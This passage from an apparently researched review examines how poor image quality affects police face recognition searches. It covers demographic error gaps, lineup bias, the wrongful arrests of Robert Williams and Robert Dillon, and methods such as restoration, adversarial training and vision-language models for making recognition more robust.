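How many leads are right also depends on how often the culprit is in the gallery, which police don't know. In 100 hypothetical searches with 14-pixel probes, if 50 of the culprits are in the gallery, the re-tuned threshold produces about 50 leads, of which 21 to 27 are right, while requiring agreement produces about 17 leads, of which 16 are right. If only 10 of the culprits are in the gallery, the re-tuned threshold produces about 38 leads, of which 4 or 5 are right, and requiring agreement produces about 5 leads, of which 3 are right.

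Another clue is whether the top-ranked person's other photographs also rank high. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, trained a small network to predict from these ranks whether the person in the probe was in the gallery. With shrunken probes and the older FaceNet model, it did little better than guessing. With AdaFace and TransFace, it was right at least 86% of the time in every demographic group. However, the researchers trained a separate network for each group and each kind of damage, and an investigator might have to guess which one to use.

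These experiments all used artificially damaged images, mostly with one kind of damage at a time. Pangelinan and colleagues tested only Black men, and their largest gallery had about a thousandth as many people as NIST's gallery of 12 million. A larger gallery contains more lookalikes, and the researchers don't know whether ten networks would still disagree about someone who isn't in the gallery if one of the 12 million looked almost identical to that person.

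### Differences between groups

Poor images affect some groups more than others. In the 2023 MORPH experiment, Bhatta and colleagues found that when probes were very blurred or small, results differed much more between women and men than between African-American and Caucasian people. Even with good probes, true matches were easiest to distinguish from strangers for African-American men and hardest for African-American women.

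Cuellar and colleagues found more false positives for Black people, especially Black women, and more misses for Black and Asian women. As image quality fell, the gaps in false positives shrank, while the gaps in misses grew. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because a gallery of 167 faces that mirrors the US population contains only about ten Black women, and because a program estimated the race of each artificial face.

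The make-up of the gallery may help explain why Black men are prominent among known wrongful arrests, even if networks tell them apart so well. False matches mostly occur between people of the same sex and race. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021), a study of unbalanced galleries, found that false matches were about ten times as likely within a group as across groups, and that a mostly male gallery put men at a disadvantage.

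A mugshot gallery in which Black men are overrepresented would contain more lookalikes for a Black suspect than for a white one. Police may also run more searches for Black suspects, but nobody has published the counts that would show this.

False match rates also differ between demographic groups when the photographs are good. In one of Grother's charts, for searches of border photographs against visa photographs, the rate is 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

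### From lookalike to lineup

After a search, police often put the candidate's photograph in a lineup with five "fillers", people they know to be innocent, and show the lineup to a witness. This is not an independent check on the search, because the software selected the candidate for resembling the culprit, and the fillers may resemble the culprit less.

Argueta and colleagues tested how much this matters with 104 participants at the University of Notre Dame. The participants studied photographs of a man until they could sort pictures of him from pictures of others. After a short break, they looked for him among six photographs. He was absent from most lineups, and in those the sixth photograph showed the stranger whom ArcFace had ranked first in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images.

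| Gallery searched | Chose the lookalike | Chose a filler (five per lineup) | Correctly chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

Participants chose the lookalike about as often as an average filler when the gallery was smallest (8.2% against 6.4%), but more than twice as often as a filler when it was largest (20.2% against 8.5%). Police search far larger galleries than any tested here.

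The comparison is imperfect because the largest gallery came from a different release of MORPH, and two of the six suspects changed between the two phases of the experiment. There were only eight suspects in all, and the participants had studied clear photographs for minutes instead of glimpsing a crime. The probes were good mugshots, so the experiment did not test blurred ones. A blurred probe might return someone who looks less like the culprit, which would make the lineup less misleading.

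Since 2026, Indiana law has barred police from holding a lineup for a suspect found by face recognition unless they have other evidence against that person.

### Robert Williams and Robert Dillon

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a shop theft he did not commit. According to TechYes, a detective had searched with a grainy still from the security video, and the software returned Williams's driver's licence photograph. Argueta and colleagues add that the search covered 49 million photographs and returned 243 candidates, and that the examiner picked the one ranked ninth. Police then showed a lineup to a security guard who had not witnessed the theft. The guard chose Williams, and police obtained a warrant and detained him for 30 hours.

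The poor still probably helped put an innocent man on the list, though a sharp one might have done the same in a search of so many photographs. The software ranked eight faces above Williams's, so people, not the software, singled him out. A guard who had not seen the thief could at best compare the photographs with the video, which repeated the software's comparison instead of checking it independently.

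A more recent case is still in court, so the details are allegations. In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon, a Florida man, for allegedly trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. According to ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, a sheriff's office employee searched with grainy surveillance pictures, and a restaurant employee then picked Dillon from a lineup. He sued in June 2026.

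*AI Facial Recognition Technology Under Scrutiny in Florida Lawsuit* reports that, according to Dillon's complaint, investigators used phone photographs of the footage playing on a computer screen. Copying the original video file would have preserved any detail lost this way, so the image quality was partly the result of an investigator's decision. The software reportedly returned Dillon as a "93% match". This doesn't mean there was a 93% chance that he was the man in the video, because that chance would depend on the size of the gallery and on whether the real suspect was in it.

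Police also had evidence against the match. The ACLU of Florida says their warrant application did not mention that the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant or that a search of licence-plate records had found no sign of Dillon's car nearby. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Dillon's lawyers also allege that the lineup witness had not seen the incident. If these claims are true, the poor image may explain how Dillon became a suspect, but not his arrest.

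Some of these errors would happen even with a better probe. Police put an old licence photograph of Porcha Woodruff in a lineup although a newer one existed, and the victim chose her. She was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, but the victim's description of the culprit did not mention a pregnancy. Investigators can also make a probe worse by editing it. Cuellar and colleagues cite an officer who pasted facial features from sharper pictures onto a poor photograph of a suspect before searching.

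### What case reports leave out

Argueta and colleagues list nine wrongful arrests in which a witness picked the wrong person from a lineup after a face recognition search. These cases show that this sequence of errors can happen, but not how often, because nobody knows how many searches police have run. Cuellar and colleagues report that at least 3,750 state and local agencies in the United States use the technology.

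The count of errors is also incomplete. Police often don't tell defendants that they used face recognition, so some people may never learn why they became suspects. Errors are more likely to become known when the suspect has a strong alibi or a determined lawyer. Searches that correctly identified a culprit, or that wasted an investigator's time without leading to an arrest, rarely make the news.

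The known cases also cannot show how much poor images raise the risk of a false match. Many of them began with grainy pictures, but many successful searches may have too, since surveillance footage is often all that police have. To measure the effect, agencies would have to record every search, the quality of the probe image, the candidate the reviewer chose and whether that candidate later proved to be the right person.

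## Attempts to make recognition more robust

Better cameras or a second photograph would prevent many of these errors, but operators can't always get either, so researchers have tried to improve the software. They have cleaned pictures before recognition, trained networks differently, adjusted networks while they run, and replaced them with general-purpose AI models. Several of these methods help with noise but often make recognition worse under other conditions.

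### Defences designed for attacks

Kang and colleagues began with methods that other researchers had developed against adversarial perturbations. The simplest are input transformations, which alter every picture slightly to try to disrupt an attacker's carefully chosen pixel changes. One rounds colours to fewer levels, another randomly resizes and pads the picture, and a third recompresses it as a JPEG.

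The three transformations made almost no difference on LFW-C. The network averaged 91.17% without them, and 91.19%, 90.71% and 90.93% with each in turn. JPEG compression raised the score under salt-and-pepper noise from 64.7% to 66.5%, but lowered it by 1 to 1.5 points under each of the other four types of noise. The transformations are probably too weak to undo the corruption. The mildest Gaussian noise already changes a typical pixel by about 20 grey levels out of 255, and rounding to 16 levels of brightness, for example, would leave most of that change in place.

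Adversarial training goes further and changes the network itself. During training, a program looks for the small change $\delta$ to each picture $x$ that most increases the loss $L$, and the network then learns from the altered picture:

$$\min_{w}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le b}L_w(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $w$ stands for the network's settings, $y$ for the correct identity and $b$ for the largest change allowed. PGD, one of the two versions in OODFace, finds $\delta$ by repeatedly taking small steps in the direction that raises the loss. The other version, TRADES, also trains on the clean picture and penalises the network when its outputs for the clean and altered pictures differ.

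The seven adversarially trained models averaged between 73.9% and 82.8% on LFW-C. The table compares four of them with undefended models that use the same loss functions.

| Model | Clean | LFW-C average | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Fog | Reduced contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no defence | 99.53% | 91.17% | 81.77% | 87.65% | 90.43% | 89.92% |
| Softmax, TRADES | 90.65% | 80.56% | 79.05% | 83.90% | 61.22% | 66.46% |
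| Softmax, PGD | 90.85% | 78.60% | 71.37% | 83.41% | 57.67% | 61.64% |
| ArcFace, no defence | 99.67% | 93.30% | 87.05% | 89.10% | 92.18% | 89.24% |
| ArcFace, TRADES | 94.92% | 82.80% | 81.08% | 80.44% | 59.14% | 62.02% |
| ArcFace, PGD | 87.07% | 76.50% | 73.78% | 79.61% | 56.44% | 59.46% |

Much of the loss in accuracy appears even on clean images, where the best of the seven defended models gets about 300 of 6,000 pairs wrong. Fog and low contrast lower the seven models' accuracy by a further 24 to 36 points each, compared with 7 to 10 points for undefended models. Five of the seven lost fewer points to defocus blur than their undefended counterparts did, but they still finished behind because they started so much lower.

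OODFace doesn't explain this pattern, but the formula suggests a reason. The training covers only changes smaller than $b$, which is commonly set to 8 grey levels per pixel. Fog and blur change many pixels by much more than that, so the training offers no protection against them.

Low contrast may be worse still, because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint differences. At level 5, a pixel that was 60 grey levels brighter than average ends up only 3 levels brighter. Most of the remaining contrast in the face would then fall within the range the network has learned to ignore. An experiment could test this by training with several values of $b$ and checking whether larger values do more harm in fog.

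### Repairing the picture first

Restoration software is designed to turn a damaged face image into a clean one before recognition. Kang and colleagues tested three such programs. GFPGAN relies on an image generator already trained to produce faces. CodeFormer builds the face from a learned dictionary of small visual parts. DiffBIR removes the damage and then redraws the detail with a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing random noise step by step.

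The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, averaged over the 19 open models.

| Corruption | GFPGAN | CodeFormer | DiffBIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise | +20.7 | +22.3 | +18.0 |
| Shot noise | +11.5 | +10.7 | +5.1 |
| Gaussian noise | +8.9 | +8.2 | +4.0 |
| Speckle noise | +8.4 | +6.9 | +3.6 |
| Impulse noise | +6.2 | +5.5 | +4.8 |
| Facial distortion | +2.1 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
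| Frost | +1.7 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| Random occlusion | −1.2 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Fog | −0.1 | −0.7 | −7.1 |
| Defocus blur | −1.3 | −2.8 | −7.6 |
| Reduced contrast | −1.6 | −2.2 | −10.5 |
| All 20 corruptions | +2.6 | +2.3 | 0.0 |

All of the overall gain comes from images corrupted by noise. On the other fifteen corruptions, GFPGAN lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 points, CodeFormer by 0.6 and DiffBIR by 2.4.

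These figures seem to describe level 3 alone, although Kang and colleagues don't say so. Every change for an individual model corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 6,000, which would be very unlikely if the figures were averages over five levels. The figures can't come from level 1 or 2, because adding CodeFormer's gain under salt-and-pepper noise would raise some models' scores at those levels above 100%. Level 3 gives the most consistent results. The table therefore can't show whether restoration works at level 5, where most models do little better than guessing on noisy images.

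If the figures are for level 3, GFPGAN removes most of the difference between models' scores on pictures with Gaussian noise. The scores ranged from 71% to 98% before restoration and from 95% to 99% after it, and the median rose from 90.1% to 97.7%. GFPGAN can't add true information about who is in a picture, so the noisy pictures must already have contained enough of it. This supports the idea that the models saw too little noise in training.

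Restoration helped the weakest models most. SphereFace gained 7.8 points on average from GFPGAN, but AdaFace, which was already strong, lost 2.1 points with GFPGAN, 2.3 with CodeFormer and 5.6 with DiffBIR. These losses are uncertain because OODFace contains two conflicting sets of AdaFace scores, whose averages differ by 1.6 points, and doesn't specify which set the comparison uses. Only the loss with DiffBIR is much larger than that difference. If the scores in the severity tables are right, AdaFace without restoration (98.5% at level 3) still scores higher than every other model with restoration.

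### How a restorer invents a face

A blurred picture is compatible with many sharp ones. To choose among them, restoration software in effect looks for the sharp face $x$ that best combines two requirements, given the damaged picture $y$:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_{x}\;p(y\mid x)\,p(x)$$

The term $p(y\mid x)$ measures how well the sharp face would explain the damaged picture, and $p(x)$ measures how typical that face is of those the software learned from. Suppose a blurred cheek could equally well have a small scar or none, and 2% of the training faces have such a scar. Then $p(y\mid x)$ is the same for both, but $p(x)$ is higher for the face without the scar, so the software draws smooth skin. If the man does have the scar, the software has removed a detail that could have identified him.

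Guo and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of the assumptions restoration software makes, such as smooth skin, a symmetrical face and features in their usual places. In one of their examples, restoration visibly improved the picture but lowered its similarity to the right person. In another, the picture looked no different, yet the right person fell far down the list of candidates. An investigator can't tell by looking at a restored face which details came from the camera and which from the software.

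### Training restoration and recognition together

Guo and colleagues looked for a way to restore only what recognition needs in turbulence-distorted video from the BRIAR collection, using AdaFace for recognition. The simplest setup, restoring every video before running recognition, barely changed the results.

| Measure | No restoration | Restore everything | Restore selected videos | Selected videos, joint training |
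|---|---|---|---|---|
| False non-match rate at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 | 37.4% | 36.5% | 36.7% | 35.9% |
| Right person among the top 20 | 87.2% | 86.5% | 86.9% | 87.4% |
| People missed when 1% of searches for outsiders return a match | 51.2% | 51.6% | 49.9% | 49.9% |

For the third column, the researchers trained a small network to predict whether restoration would help a given video. It skips videos that are already good enough and those in which restoration would probably lower the right person's rank. In about 64% of their 1,689 test videos, the right person ranked first both before and after restoration, so restoring those videos was unnecessary.

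For the last column, they let recognition errors guide the restorer's training:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{AdaFace}}+\lambda\,\lVert R_{\text{teacher}}(y)-R_{\text{student}}(y)\rVert_1$$

The first term is AdaFace's usual loss on the restored face. The second compares the restorer in training (the student) with a frozen copy of the original (the teacher), and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that comparison. Without the second term, the quality of the restorer's pictures fell from 31.9 to 15.7 decibels, and searches missed 52.5% of people, more than with no restoration.

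Restoring the face before aligning it, rather than after, also reduced the share of people that searches missed, from 51.4% to 49.9%. Aligning first gives the restorer a tightly cropped face without its surroundings, and small differences in alignment between frames make a video jitter.

In tests by Guo and colleagues, the best system gained 1.5, 0.2 and 1.3 points over no restoration, an average of 1.0. Their introduction says a task-aware system can gain over 3% on all their measures, but even as relative changes, only the fall in the false non-match rate, at 4%, exceeds 3%. On a subset with especially strong long-range turbulence, the right person appeared in the top 20 in 46.7% of searches with a restorer trained on realistic simulations, up from 45.3%.

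Another of their experiments suggests that adding low-quality footage to the training set helps more than restoring the test images. They trained a vision transformer on ordinary web photographs and tested it on low-quality images, where it put the right person in the top 20 in 65.1% of searches. Restoring the test images raised this to 67.2%. Adding real low-quality BRIAR footage to the training set instead raised it to 73.9%, and restoration then added only 0.6 points. Some of the gain from the added footage may come from learning the look of BRIAR's cameras, but it is much larger than any gain from restoration.

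### Cleaning the training data

Training sets also contain mistakes, which developers could remove without collecting new pictures. *Different Defects, Different Effects* (Dias, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) examined MS1MV3, a widely used set of 5.18 million images of 93,431 people, and found five kinds of defect even though other researchers had already cleaned the set.

Near-identical copies of a picture were by far the most common. To find them, the researchers gave each image a short code that changes little when the picture changes slightly, then compared the codes within each person's folder. At their preferred setting, removing the extra copies cut the dataset by 15.4%, or about 800,000 images.

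They also found 1,887 cases in which one person's photographs were split across two or more labels. They detected these by comparing the average embeddings of different folders and then requiring several separate pictures in each folder to match. Such splits directly harm training because the loss pushes apart photographs that the network should bring together. The remaining defects were badly cropped faces (0.55% of images), pictures with a second prominent face (0.24%), and drawings, statues and other images that weren't photographs of real people (0.98%).

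Dias and colleagues then trained the same network twice on each version of the dataset, using ArcFace's loss. The table gives average accuracy on five standard test sets and the reduction in training steps needed to match the original dataset's best score.

| Training set | Average accuracy | Fewer steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.20% | – |
| Near-copies removed | 97.27% | 23.7% |
| Same number of images removed at random | 97.18% | did not reliably match the original |
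| Split identities merged | 97.23% | 21.8% |
| Non-photographs removed | 97.23% | 21.8% |
| All invalid images removed, including bad crops and second faces | 97.19% | did not reliably match the original |
| Split identities merged, then near-copies removed | 97.26% | 24.3% |

As a control, the random removal took the same number of images from each person as the removal of near-copies did, so a smaller dataset can't explain the faster training. But the gain in accuracy is tiny, about four pairs in 6,000, and the researchers chose the best point in each network's training using the same five test sets. On IJB-C, which they didn't use for that choice, the network trained without near-copies missed 3.65% of genuine matches at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, while the original network missed 3.61%.

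The audit therefore provides good evidence that networks can be trained with fewer resources, but little evidence about robustness, because the researchers did not test any of the networks on corrupted images. They also deliberately kept blurred and partly covered faces in the dataset. Testing the networks on LFW-C would show whether cleaner data helps with corrupted images.

### Adjusting the network while it runs

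Retraining isn't always possible, for instance on a small device or when the operator isn't allowed to keep users' photographs. Test-time adaptation instead changes a few of the network's settings as new pictures arrive, without knowing who is in them. *Lightweight Test-time Adaptation for Robust Out-of-distribution Face Recognition in Web Services* (2025) applies one such method, Tent, to face recognition.

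The researchers tested it on their own Korean Senior Face benchmark, which has ten web photographs each of 70 Korean celebrities, mostly in their sixties to eighties. They formed 3,000 different-person pairs and 3,000 of the 3,150 possible same-person pairs. Because the test uses nearly every same-person pair, one person with an unusual face can affect more than 40 results. Six versions of ArcFace, AdaFace and TopoFR scored between 99.0% and 99.2% on the clean photographs.

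Tent works on the network's batch normalisation layers, which keep internal signals on a standard scale:

$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^{2}+\epsilon}}$$

Here $x$ is a signal, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are its mean and variance, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A network normally uses the mean and variance from its training pictures. Suppose a signal usually varies by about 2 units, but by only 0.1 in washed-out photographs. Dividing by 2 leaves a variation of 0.05, which has little effect on later layers. Dividing by 0.1, the value for the new pictures, brings the variation back to 1.

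Tent also adjusts two settings in each of these layers so that a classifier's output favours one label more strongly over the others. A face recognition network has no labels after training, so the researchers treated the numbers in the embedding as label scores. It is unclear why this should help, because no single number in an embedding stands for a person. Accuracy fell when they repeated this adjustment three times per batch instead of once, so most of the benefit probably comes from the updated means and variances, though they did not test those alone.

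The table shows TopoFR's accuracy on the Korean benchmark before and after adaptation, with batches of 48 pictures.

| Corruption | Level 3 before | Level 3 after | Level 5 before | Level 5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced contrast | 92.0% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 78.3% |
| Speckle noise | 85.2% | 91.3% | 62.6% | 79.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 88.4% | 92.2% | 60.7% | 73.8% |
| Frost | 87.0% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 83.9% |
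| Facial distortion | 82.2% | 81.6% | 70.2% | 71.2% |
| Saturation | 99.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 96.1% |
| Pixelation | 97.5% | 97.6% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Zoom blur | 96.6% | 96.6% | 92.4% | 90.4% |
| Spatter | 96.0% | 95.4% | 84.1% | 81.9% |
| Defocus blur | 78.6% | 72.6% | 65.6% | 63.9% |

The study's headline gain of 41.5% is a relative increase for low contrast at level 5, where accuracy rose by 23 percentage points. Even then, the network misjudged more than one pair in five. At level 5, accuracy fell for five of the ten corruptions, including zoom blur, which the study lists among its successes. Rescaling can amplify a faint signal, but it can't restore detail that blur has removed.

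Before adaptation, the average distance between embeddings of washed-out photographs was 0.11 for two photographs of the same person and 0.12 for photographs of different people. On clean photographs from CPLFW, a test set with varied poses, the same network's averages were 0.56 and 1.00. A system with a threshold set on clean photographs would therefore have accepted almost every stranger. Adaptation moved the averages for washed-out photographs to 0.75 and 0.90. This would prevent most of the false acceptances, though the system might now reject many genuine users.

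Some of the published figures are unreliable. The unadapted score for low contrast at level 5 is 55.35% in one table and 52.82% in another, for the same network and photographs. In the comparison of test sets, several CFP-FP scores match scores for the Korean benchmark or LFW to two decimal places, which suggests copying errors. These problems are too small to explain the gains under noise and low contrast, but they make it risky to conclude that elderly Koreans' faces are harder to recognise in damaged images.

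Adaptation also needs a batch of pictures with similar damage. On AgeDB-30, a test set with large age gaps, accuracy under the strongest Gaussian noise rose from 60.6% to 70.3% with batches of 48 and to 72.7% with batches of 256. A camera in a busy place could supply such batches, but a phone captures one face at a time. An operator might also have to recompute the stored embeddings, since the adapted network produces different embeddings for the same faces.

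### Asking a vision-language model

Vision-language models take pictures and text as input and answer in text. Kang and colleagues gave four of them corrupted pairs of faces and asked for a 1 if both showed the same person and a 0 otherwise. The two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Plus, scored 98.98% and 87.76%, results that Kang and colleagues call promising. The two open models, LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL2.5, scored 52.04% and 50.00% because they answered 0 almost every time.

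GPT-4o-mini's score is higher than AdaFace's average on LFW-C, but it is probably based on very few comparisons. OODFace doesn't report how many, but the smallest sample that could produce all four scores is 98, with 97, 86, 51 and 49 correct answers. Multiples of 98 and some much larger samples are also possible. The full set of 6,000 LFW pairs can't produce these scores, because no whole number of correct answers out of 6,000 rounds to 87.76%.

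If the sample was 98 pairs, GPT-4o-mini made one mistake, and the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 94.4% to almost 100%. AdaFace's 96.8% is well within that range. The interval for Qwen-VL-Plus is about 80% to 93%. Twenty corruptions at five levels each make 100 conditions, so there would be less than one pair per condition. About half of the pairs would show different people, and a model that made no mistakes on those 49 could still have a false match rate of nearly 6%. The models may also have seen these faces in training, since LFW consists of celebrity photographs that have been on the web since 2007.

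Larger tests of open models are far less encouraging. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) asked 27 open models to answer yes or no to whether two clean images showed the same person, using thousands of pairs from each of several standard test sets. Eight models scored within two percentage points of 50% on LFW. The table compares the best of the 27 with a dedicated face recognition network trained with AdaFace's loss.

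| Test set | Qwen2-VL-7B | Dedicated network |
|---|---|---|
| LFW | 93.28% | 99.83% |
| CFP-FP (frontal and profile) | 86.93% | 98.27% |
| CPLFW (varied poses) | 75.28% | 92.08% |
| CALFW (age gaps) | 71.95% | 95.45% |
| AgeDB-30 (30-year age gaps) | 66.03% | 98.28% |

On LFW, Qwen2-VL-7B made about 400 mistakes and the dedicated network about 10. Larger models were not reliably better. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 79.3% on LFW, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 89.5%.

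A yes-or-no answer also gives the operator no threshold to adjust. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, therefore asked nine open models how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that two pictures showed the same person. They report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. On 10,000 comparisons sampled from IJB-C, FaceLLM-8B, a model fine-tuned on faces, had the lowest rate at 5.1%. The best general-purpose model reached 8.5%. On RFW, a set of 24,000 pairs divided equally among four ethnic groups, these rates rose to 29.5% and 34.4%.

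Öztürk and colleagues suggest that IJB-C was easier because each comparison can use many pictures of a person, so the models' errors partly average out. Most of the models could not be set to a strict false match rate because they tend to repeat a few round numbers as scores. Only four gave scores fine enough to set a rate of 1 in 1,000, and one model used only two different scores.

Speed is another obstacle. The IJB-C sample took about 20 days per model on a high-end graphics processor, or nearly three minutes per comparison. A dedicated network computes one embedding per photograph and can then quickly compare it with millions of others, whereas a vision-language model used this way has to process each pair of photographs from scratch.

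Neither of these studies used corrupted pictures or commercial models, so they don't directly contradict GPT-4o-mini's result. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found considerable room for improvement. But its 5,000 multiple-choice questions cover many tasks besides matching faces, and Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel point out that the scores aren't comparable with ordinary recognition accuracy. To test the claim in *OODFace* properly, researchers would need to give a current commercial model several thousand corrupted image pairs of people who are not famous, and report false matches separately.
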